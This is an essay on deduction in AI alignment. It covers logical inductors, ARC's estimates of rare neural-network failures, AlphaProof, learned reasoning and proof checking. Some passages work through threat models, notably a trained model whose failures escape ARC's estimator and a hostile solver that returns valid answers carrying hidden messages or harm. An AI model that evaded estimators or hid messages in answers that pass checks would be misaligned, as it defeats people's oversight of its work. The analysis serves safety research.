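Defining a logical inductor does not guarantee that one exists. The prices have to prevent exploitation by infinitely many traders at once, and each trader's orders depend on the prices.

With one sentence and two traders, the solution is simple. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, one trader orders 0.6 − p shares, so it buys below 60 cents and sells above. The other has half the weight and orders ½(0.3 − p) shares. At 50 cents, the first buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth. Their orders cancel, so a market with this price loses nothing to the pair, whether the sentence is true or false.

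Garrabrant and colleagues extend this to all efficient traders with an algorithm that does the following on each day n:

1. Take the first n traders from a list that contains every efficient trader.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any order that could push a copy's losses past its budget in a plausible world.
3. Add up all the orders, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
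4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

The combined order can therefore never gain more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which stays below $1. Suppose some efficient trader could exploit the market. One of its budgeted copies would make unlimited profits, and even a tiny fixed share of those profits would be unlimited. All the other copies together can lose at most $2 after weighting. The combined order would then make unlimited profits too, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

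The search in the last step is guaranteed to succeed only because traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would win every time. But if its orders must vary continuously, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. A logical inductor's prices for sentences like this one approach 50 cents, which is how it can assign sensible probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox.

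### A distant digit of pi

An inductor's price for a statement about a distant digit of pi shows how it deals with a fact it has not yet worked out. The nth digit would be too easy, since a trader can compute it by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out in full. The digit at that position is a fixed fact of arithmetic, but no trader could compute it for an unimaginably long time.

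For each of these digits, there is a sentence stating that it is a 7. Suppose one in ten of these sentences is true and no efficient method can tell which. If the market priced them at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each of 100 sentences, taking in $15 and paying out about $10. If the market priced them at 5 cents, the trader could buy those 100 shares for $5 and collect about $10. To limit its risk, the trader could hold one share at a time and wait for the deductive process to settle that digit before trading again. The waits would be very long, but the criterion has no time limit. Either mispricing would eventually earn the trader unlimited money, so the price of the nth sentence on day n has to approach 10 cents.

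The price of each sentence stays near 10 cents until the deductive process determines its digit. The price then rises to $1 if the digit is a 7 and falls to $0 otherwise. Further computation causes this change, without any observation of the world. A logically omniscient reasoner would have priced each sentence at $1 or $0 from the start.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collect 17 properties that people had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. No algorithm can have all of them, but theirs has 12. They designed it so that a computer can run it and efficient traders cannot exploit it. The other ten properties follow from the second of these.

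One consequence is that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make 20 cents each time. Another consequence is that the prices are coherent in the limit, meaning that the price of every theorem approaches $1, the price of every contradiction approaches $0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

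A logical inductor is guaranteed to learn patterns before it has proofs. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though no single proof covers all inputs. For each input n, the sentence "the output on n is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, but the only way to prove it is to run the program. If the proof for input n arrives on day 2ⁿ, the proof for input 30 arrives on day 1,073,741,824, but an inductor that has learned the pattern gives the sentence a high price by day 30. If it priced such sentences at 90 cents forever, a trader could keep buying them and make 10 cents each time a proof arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of his others.

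None of these guarantees sets a time limit. No program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to push the price of any given theorem above any given level, such as 99 cents. If one could, we could run the inductor for that long and check the price of any sentence, and a price still below the level would show that the sentence was not a theorem. We could then tell theorems from all other sentences, which no program can do for a theory as rich as arithmetic.

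The algorithm is also extremely slow, because it finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of prices one after another. For only 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists. Nor can anyone focus it on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

A discussion of *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* centres on whether guarantees of this kind are worth having. Critics compare the algorithm to a bot that writes out every possible string of characters and so eventually produces every great novel. Defenders reply that simple traders should be more useful than complicated ones, so the order in which the algorithm considers them is not arbitrary. They add that Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can run, was also worth studying. The defenders seem right that the algorithm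 has value as theory, though the critics are right that the theorems don't guarantee what an inductor will have learned by any given day. Theorists have continued to generalise the idea, and *Market Logic I* sketches a similar market that does not assume a particular logic.

### A gap in understanding or a source of misalignment

Soares presented this research as a response to a general concern, not to one concrete failure. He worried that developers might build systems with highly capable reasoning that they did not understand, and that such systems would be much harder to align. An argument this general is hard to refute, but its generality also limits what logical induction can show about deduction.

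A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so if it goes wrong, some of those probabilities are inaccurate. (Whether a trader inside it could predict well in order to gain influence is a separate question.) None of the theorems describes a system with acceptable values that reasons its way to unacceptable ones. In Taylor's five steps, too, the bad goal comes with a subsystem that training or search selected because it performs well, not from deduction. The same thing could happen with a subsystem that had learned effective habits and never deduced anything. This part of the argument is therefore a reason to worry about selection, which methods for aligning learning already have to address.

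MIRI has a better case that poor reasoning can add errors. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a system that designs a successor more intelligent than itself. The first system cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter, so it has to rely on general arguments about how the successor reasons. If those arguments are subtly wrong, a system with good aims could build one with bad aims, and training the first system well would not necessarily prevent this. Logical induction helps with only a small part of the problem. Roughly, if an inductor learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it already gives that sentence at least 95%. This result holds only in the long run, and it covers the inductor's trust in its own later probabilities, not the aims of a different system.

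The work mainly exposed a gap in understanding and partly filled it, but it has not yet led to a practical method for reasoning as Shannon's tree did for chess. A chess program can search the first few moves of the tree and estimate the rest, whereas in 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues could only suggest trying a market with a small collection of simple traders to see whether it worked. The learned theorem prover from the previous section judged which steps were promising without any such theory. This suggests that developers can get effective reasoning without first understanding it, as Soares feared.

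### Deduction as a way to inspect networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, also studies how to make good guesses about facts that would take too much computation to work out. Its researchers talk about the probabilities that a smart gambler with limited computing power would assign, such as 50% that the trillionth digit of pi is even. But they want to estimate facts about neural networks, such as how often a network will do something catastrophic.

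The usual way to find out how a network behaves is to run it on many inputs. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, calls this inductive, because it assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. This method works badly for rare behaviour. If a network fails on one input in 100 million, a test on a million random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures. A *deductive estimate* instead calculates the network's behaviour from its structure. Wu uses "deductive" loosely, since the calculation can include steps that are only plausible, such as treating two quantities as independent when nobody can work out how they are related.

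Wu illustrates this with the number of valid Sudoku grids. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the 81 cells with digits, and a random row, column or subgrid has a chance of 9!/9⁹ of containing every digit once. If all 27 of these constraints were independent, the number of valid grids would be

9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷ ≈ 0.00003.

This estimate is far too low, since at least one Sudoku exists. Wu then starts from grids in which all nine subgrids are valid and treats only the 18 rows and columns as independent, which raises the estimate to 15,218. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

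Much of the remaining error comes from counting redundant constraints. Three subgrids side by side contain every digit exactly three times, so if two of their three rows are valid, the third must be too. The same goes for columns. This leaves 12 constraints instead of 18, and the estimate becomes about 3 × 10¹⁹. Counting exactly how the three rows can fit together, while still treating rows as independent of columns, gives about 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.2% of the truth. Assuming independence causes little error once the calculation includes the right structure, but without that structure the answer is wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

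Neural networks raise the same difficulty. Suppose that a network computes 3a + 4b from two internal signals, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that it fails if the result exceeds 30. If the signals are independent, the result has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, so the network fails on about one input in a billion, which one can calculate without running it. But if training has made the two signals always equal, the result is 7a, which has a standard deviation of 7, and the network fails on about nine inputs in a million. An estimate that assumes independence is then too low by a factor of about 9,000.

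Wu tested methods of this kind by estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Estimates that extrapolated from the models' internal activations were much better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for this, was better still. Deductive estimates were more successful in an experiment with a small network on an artificial task. Tiny changes to the network's settings usually leave its accuracy unchanged, so ordinary training cannot improve accuracy directly. Wu trained the network on a deductive estimate of its accuracy, which often worked better than the standard training objective.

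*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a more recent and personal account of the programme by an ARC researcher. The plan is to watch a model during training, note the structure that training adds, and use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model will fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

The account explains the approach with an example from number theory. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 530 of the first 1,000 numbers checked score +1 and 470 score −1, for a total of +60. A sampler would estimate the average as 60/1,000, or 0.06. ARC's kind of estimator starts from zero, because there is a good argument that the two cases balance, and treats each score as uninformative about the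 others. Each result then changes only its own term in the average, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. Mathematicians have proved that the two cases balance in the long run. But the estimator's answer could be badly wrong if the scores were related in some way that it ignored.

One of the programme's best results concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, with normally distributed inputs. Estimating a network's average output to within 0.001 by sampling takes about a million runs if the output typically varies by about 1, and halving the error takes four times as many. ARC has an algorithm that passes summary statistics from layer to layer and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling. However, that accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and trained weights are far from random.

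ARC's researchers expect that whenever a trained network departs from such an estimate, some structure explains why. They do not yet have a general way to find or describe that structure, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Finding it in a finished network may be impossible in the worst case, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behavior. The researchers therefore plan to watch the network as it trains.

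In this plan, deduction is used to check what a system has learned, and errors in that check could let a misaligned system pass. Training a model until its estimated failure rate is low favours models that rarely fail, but also models whose failures the estimate misses, such as the network with two equal signals. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when models are trained to lower its estimates, but it has not yet built one for trained networks.

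## The case that modern inference is itself learned

ARC's methods deal with trained networks, and some researchers think the whole question about deduction is a question about trained networks, because modern AI systems learn to reason in training.

### Christiano's and Dewey's versions

Christiano gave a version of this reply in 2017, in the comments under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*. Christiano had three reasons for concentrating on learning:

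- It was already the dominant component of powerful AI, which made it both more urgent and easier to study.
- It posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion.
- It seemed to be the hard part of analysing the alternatives. When Christiano tried to analyse evolution, brain-like designs or explicit reasoning, learning was where the analysis got stuck.

The last reason is a reply to Taylor's list of systems whose power nobody could explain as learning. If Christiano is right, a solution for learning would also remove most of the difficulty in those systems. But the evidence is one researcher's experience of getting stuck, and a logician might have got stuck on a different problem. Christiano also accepted that people would need to understand deliberation better before being confident in any alignment scheme.

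Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's grantmaking for technical AI safety, made a related case against MIRI's programme in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He proposed training AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. Such a system could learn rules of thumb and sanity checks as well as formal logic, and a very harmful decision would have to result from steps that people endorse. It could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people more often in them.

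Dewey put rough numbers on the comparison:

- 25% that a theory of the kind MIRI wanted would apply to early advanced AI systems.
- 20% that such a theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research.
- 75% that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, was more promising.
- 10% that MIRI's theory would be very helpful once that other research was taken into account.

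Dewey argued that if systems can learn to reason from humans, a theory of reasoning has little to add, but still wanted funders to support some of MIRI's work. Dewey also named parts of the theory that might turn out to be necessary for reliability, including logical uncertainty and a benign universal prior. Such a prior gives every computable hypothesis some initial probability without giving influence to hypotheses that predict well for purposes of their own. Dewey also allowed that a system much more powerful than a human might be significantly harder to align if it had learned its rules of reasoning than if people had specified them formally. Very little research existed on that point.

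A commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that most of the problems with his approach would also arise for MIRI, because logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning. This seems right, since a logical inductor improves by giving traders with good records more influence over its prices. Even a formal theory of reasoning can therefore be based on learning.

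Dewey pointed out that the proposal differs from the usual way of training AI systems. In most systems, methods of making decisions emerge as a by-product of learning to do something else, such as earn reward. Learned reasoning can therefore be reasoning that people approved or reasoning that only earned reward. Dewey's optimism was about the first kind.

### Taking a prover apart

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, combines learned and hand-written parts in a way that makes the reply easy to test. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its design. It writes proofs in Lean using *tactics*, which are small programs that each carry a proof forward by a step. An attempt on a theorem goes like this:

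1. Lean displays the current hypotheses and the goals that remain.
2. A neural network with 3 billion parameters takes in this display, proposes several tactics and estimates how many steps are left.
3. Lean runs each tactic and discards the invalid ones.
4. A tree search chooses which of the resulting positions to explore next, and the cycle repeats.
5. When no goals remain, Lean checks the finished proof.

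Suppose the theorem is that for every number n there is a larger prime. A good first tactic is to consider the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers up to n. If n is 4, then n! + 1 is 25, and its smallest prime factor is 5. This works for every n because n! + 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any number from 2 to n, so its prime factors are all larger than n. Lean can confirm each step of this argument, but its rules don't single out n! + 1 from all the other numbers someone could consider, so that choice is left to the network, which learned how to make it.

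AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or symbols) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on them. Each tactic carried a one-point penalty, which favoured short proofs. The network then trained on its successful attempts, with human proofs making up a tenth of the examples in this phase. The rest only had to pass Lean's check, without a person approving the reasoning.

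The tree search is hand-written. For each tactic it has available, it computes a score, which in simplified form is

value + c × p × √N / (n + 1).

The value reflects how close the tactic seems to bring the proof to being finished, and p is the probability the network gave the tactic. N is how many times the search has tried any tactic from this position, n is how many times it has tried this one, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the network gave tactic A a probability of 60% and tactic B 10%. After 99 tries of A and one of B, the second part of the score is 0.6 × 10/100 = 0.06 for A and 0.1 × 10/2 = 0.5 for B. The search will now try B unless A's value is more than 0.44 higher, so a rule that engineers wrote can override the network's learned preference for A.

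Lean's proof checker and tactics are also ordinary code. One tactic, *linarith*, solves problems about linear inequalities, so a single suggestion from the network can start a long deduction by hand-written code.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them. This is also learning, because it changes the network's weights. Developers who tested the network at the end of its main training would therefore have tested different weights from the ones that produce the proof.

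Hubert and colleagues measured how much search and extra training each contribute. The times below are for one TPU, a Google chip for AI, and the problems come from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry problems) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
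| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of test-time training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of test-time training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With 360 times as much search, the same network solved 10.5 percentage points more of the Olympiad problems. The network was not trained further, so the hand-written search adds capability without additional learning. But search achieves little without a good network to guide it. The fully trained network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, and earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. Through training, the network had learned to do some of the work previously done by search, much as Christiano's scheme is meant to train a fast agent on the results of slow deliberation.

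At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model guessed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Each of its three solutions took two to three days of test-time training. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

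So the reply is right about AlphaProof's judgement but not about its exploration. A method for aligning learning would cover the network's suggestions and ratings, but not the search rule or the tactics. This gap does little harm in AlphaProof because Lean checks every proof and rejects invalid ones. The planner in Christiano's scheme was dangerous because it could choose a plan whose score was mistakenly high. If AlphaProof's network rates a hopeless position too highly, the search only wastes time.

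### Provers in late 2026

Since then, language models have gone far beyond Olympiad problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* lists the main results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A month later, it released 706 significant results at once.

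Researchers now often use Lean to check a proof after they have found it. OpenAI formalised its whole Navier–Stokes result in Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026), and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on a rival proof, held back one result because the Lean verification had not finished.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an internal version of Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct a day later.

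Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines how Levent Alpöge and Claude found the proof they claim. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, but his proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge's note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length as √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000 transformations. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me". There were tens of such surprises, and Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

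This is good evidence that a trained model can supply the ideas in a very hard deduction, but weaker evidence that nothing else was involved. Alpöge describes a mathematician working with a language model, which sounds very different from AlphaProof's tree search, though the description doesn't rule out that ordinary search programs also helped.

An earlier result shows more clearly what deduction added. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof uses many things that people had toyed with but had not put together. As with Kraitchik's way of factoring 2041, much of the material already existed but had not been combined.

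### Reasoning in text

The reply best fits language models that reason by writing. The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, a short program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Beyond this loop, the deduction needs no program outside the network. If the model drops a mistaken approach and goes back, it does so in the text it writes, whereas AlphaProof uses a separate program to decide when to go back.

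Developers train such models by giving them problems and rewarding successful attempts, which they often identify by comparing the final answer with a known solution. Hubert and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with showing how well this works. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, both in training and when answering. So if going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens of reasoning let a model solve another 10% of the problems, going on to 100,000 would add about another 10%. In 2025, Hubert and colleagues wrote that the Olympiad was still out of reach for language models, but by the following May one had resolved the unit distance conjecture.

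In a model like this, the same training produces both the knowledge and the habits of reasoning, so there is hardly any separate deductive component to align. But these models mostly learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, which don't require anyone to approve of the steps. Dewey contrasted this way of learning with learning from humans.

Such a reward can also reinforce a bad step. Striking out both 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, and striking out both 9s in 19/95 gives 1/5. Both answers are correct, so a model that used this trick on these two problems in training would earn full reward. On 13/39 the trick gives 1/9, but the right answer is 1/3. Lean would have rejected the step the first time. A more varied set of problems would expose this trick quickly, but subtler mistakes might survive much more training.

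Developers also give models tools such as calculators, code and Lean, so some of the deduction is not learned. The model still learns when to use a tool and what to do with the result.

### Search and deduction inside networks

Several studies have examined the internals of trained networks because behaviour alone cannot show whether a network has learned to deduce or has only learned patterns that give the right answers.

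The clearest evidence of search comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a small network makes plans and acts on them despite model-free training, like the kind ALBA was meant to align. The network had trained on 250 million moves.

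They first trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal activations. For each square of the board, a probe took the 32 activations at that position and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), a probe has only 160 weights, so it is too simple to plan by itself. Probes that used the activations did far better than probes that used only the board, which suggests the network had already computed where the boxes would go.

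The predictions for all the squares together form a plan, and Bush and colleagues could watch it develop. The network extended the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, building several routes at once. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with another. Forcing the agent to stand still for five moves gave the network more time to compute, and the plans improved.

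To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations to represent the long route. The agent itself took the long route in 90% to 99% of puzzles, depending on which of the network's three layers they changed, compared with about 30% after random changes. In puzzles where the routes were for a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% after random changes.

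These results all come from an 8 × 8 board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another game and another type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch to perform deduction. In one task, the network receives five rules, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E, and must decide whether A → E follows. A network with only two layers learned to write out the chain A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E and then answer yes. It relied largely on *induction heads*, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. If the chain has reached B, the network finds B → C among the rules and continues with C.

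Networks trained without written steps could not learn the task unless the examples contained a statistical bias they could exploit. Writing out the steps may help partly because a network has a fixed number of layers. Maltoni and Ferrara describe earlier work in which a six-layer network found its way through a tree by climbing one level per layer. For deeper trees, it followed several paths in parallel and then joined them. A network that writes down its steps can keep going as long as it has room to write.

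These networks are far smaller than commercial models, and Maltoni and Ferrara warn that large models may not use the same mechanisms. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined four existing language models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems covered 11 rules of logic and took one or two steps each, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For example, a prompt might state that A is true, B is false, and C is "not A or not B", which makes C true. Changing B to true makes C false. Chen and colleagues ran both versions, copied activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the answer moved back towards "true".

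In all four models, the facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. The order was the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text.

However, the analysis covers only pairs of problems that a model got right in both versions. With the facts first, those made up about 76% of pairs for the two Qwen models, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both versions right a quarter of the time, so luck may account for many of Llama's and Mistral's successes. Maltoni and Ferrara also note that studies of this type often can't rule out sophisticated shortcuts that only approximate logic.

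The evidence that training can produce real search and deduction is therefore strong for small networks on narrow tasks. For large language models, it covers much shorter deductions than the ones they now carry out. The findings support the reply, because nobody programmed these procedures. But they also fit Taylor's account of subsystem reasoning, because the Sokoban agent learned its two-way search without being programmed to, and it took a dedicated study to find it.

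### What training has examined

A learned procedure can reach conclusions that never came up in training. Maltoni and Ferrara's task with five rules has about 469 billion possible examples, so a million training examples would cover about one in 469,000 of them. This does no harm if the network has learned the right rule, which works equally well on the rest. But if it has learned something like the trick with the 6s, nobody may notice until the trick fails.

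Running the procedure for longer takes it further from what training covered. AlphaProof's developers could extend its search from two minutes to twelve hours without changing its weights, and it then proved theorems it had not reached before. A safety test that allowed only short searches would have missed those results. The same applies to a language model that is allowed to write more than it could in its tests.

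It is also hard to predict how far a trained reasoner will get. According to thezvi, the mathematician Terence Tao said thirty-five days before Alpöge's announcement that the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would solve any further Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. People can also have a result before they have examined it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in IBTimes' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

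Defenders of the reply can answer that this is the ordinary problem of generalisation. Every learned system meets cases that its training did not include, so a method for aligning learned systems has to deal with them anyway. That seems right, so deduction is probably not a separate source of misalignment in a model that reasons in text. But deduction does make generalisation harder. Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a reasoner builds each conclusion on earlier ones and can end up far from anything in its training.

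A commenter on Taylor's post raised this difficulty with Christiano, arguing that if part of a system is an opaque learned component, people can at best show that its conclusions match those careful humans would reach, and no amount of data rules out rare cases where the two differ. Christiano replied that an aligned system has to be competent and help people stay in control while they work out what they want, but does not have to reach the same conclusions as humans. He argued that it is therefore enough to show that the system's reasoning does not introduce bad optimization. This is a lower standard, but it still applies to conclusions nobody has looked at, so testing a sample would not be enough to show that a system meets it. Someone would need an argument about the reasoning procedure itself, or a way to check each conclusion as it arrives.

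## The case that checked deduction is safe whoever does it

Lean checks formal proofs, and if it works as intended, it does not matter whether the prover was honest, careless or hostile. If Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Lean accepted it, people could trust the proof without knowing Claude's aims. On this view, people can safely use deductions from systems they do not know how to align, because they only have to trust the checker, which has no aims.

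The check matters because unchecked reasoning by AI has often been wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents a system for turning research papers into Lean proofs, cites an earlier attempt by Google DeepMind to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Reviewers graded 200 of the AI's candidate solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct".

### Checking a solver's answer

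In a 2017 comment discussion on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, Dai doubted that people could trust a reasoning process with an opaque component, meaning a complex object that nobody designed to be easy to reason about. Christiano asked whether this ruled out ordinary aids such as a toaster, a relativity textbook or a *SAT solver*. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true, and Dai answered that it is safe for certain purposes because its user can verify the solutions.

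Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Suppose the solver returns a = true, b = false, c = true. The user can check each bracket in turn. The first is true because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false. The solver's reasons for choosing this answer don't affect the check. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but if it has 400 brackets, checking one assignment takes only 400 short steps.

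An answer of "no solution" is harder to check. Consider

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c).

If the solver reports that nothing makes this true, the user has no assignment to try out. A solver that wanted to hide a solution could give the same report. The user should therefore ask for a *certificate*, a record of the reasoning that a simple program can check. Here it needs only three steps:

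1. If a were false, the first two brackets would require b to be both true and false. So a is true.
2. If a were true, the last two brackets would require c to be both true and false. So a is false.
3. These conclusions contradict each other, so there is no solution.

Certificates for larger formulas can be enormous, but each step stays easy to check.

### Choosing among valid answers

Christiano replied that solutions from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything". Even the formula with three brackets has a second solution (a = false, b = true, c = false). Both pass the check, so the solver decides which one the user gets. If a formula has a million solutions, the choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, enough for a short hidden message.

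The choice among valid answers can also do harm directly. Suppose a city asks for a bus timetable that satisfies 500 rules, and millions of timetables do. A hostile solver could return the one that causes the most trouble in ways the rules don't cover, and that timetable would still pass all 500 checks.

A reply to Christiano suggested that people could at least use such a solver to break encryption safely. This is a good example because a number like 8051 has only one pair of prime factors, so the solver can only give the right answer or withhold it. (It is safe for the user, at any rate, if not for the people whose messages the user can now read.)

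Something similar works for theorems. People could run the prover and checker on a sealed computer that reports only whether the proof passed, and then delete the proof. The prover would control only a yes or no, and it could not get a yes for a false theorem if the checker was sound. But mathematicians usually want to learn from the proof, and someone who asks for a plan or a program needs the plan or program itself. Another option is to ask for the first solution in alphabetical order, which leaves the solver no choice about which solution to give. The solver would then have to prove that no earlier solution exists, and that proof may be very long.

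### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend checking from theorems to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions.
- A *safety specification* states a property that the system must have.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

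Suppose an AI system designs the controls for a warehouse robot. The specification requires that the robot never hit a person who is standing still. In the world model, the robot travels at 2 metres per second, detects people 1.5 metres ahead, and slows by at least 2 metres per second every second when it brakes. Its stopping distance is then at most 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre, so it always stops at least half a metre short. Anyone can check this calculation, and the result doesn't depend on who designed the controls or why.

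However, the proof gives no protection where the model is wrong. If the floor is wet and the robot slows only half as quickly, it needs 2 metres to stop and hits the person. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. For example, the designers could assume a wet floor and fit a sensor that detects people 2.5 metres ahead. This would not help with an effect the model leaves out, such as a load sliding off the front when the robot brakes.

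*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a framework but does not prove any particular advanced system safe. Later work has looked for ways to obtain the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are also suitable for formal analysis, and cites research in which a learned model's error can be measured. If the robot's braking estimate is off by at most 0.2, for example, the worst stopping distance is about 1.1 metres, and the original proof still holds with a margin. But the proposal is still largely a vision, and an error measured on dry floors may not hold on wet ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review that draws on 163 works, warns against inferring safety from a model's predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can also lead to unsafe decisions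 and can persist when the model updates.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares argues that anyone who could state a theorem whose proof would make the world safe would already have done most of the work of making it safe. Suppose people want to prove that an optimiser is aligned. An optimiser takes a description of what each action leads to and returns an action. Proving that a perfect one exists is easy, because a program could in principle compare every action and pick the best, but the proof has no practical use. A more useful theorem might be that the optimiser finds a good action with limited computing power.

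Even that theorem would guarantee a good action only if the description was correct. To write the description, people would need a usable model of the world, a way to calculate what follows from each action, and a way to judge the results. Soares thinks that people who had all this could directly describe how to build an aligned system, without needing a theorem prover to find one. He does not rule out a much simpler theorem that would help, but he had not heard of a candidate.

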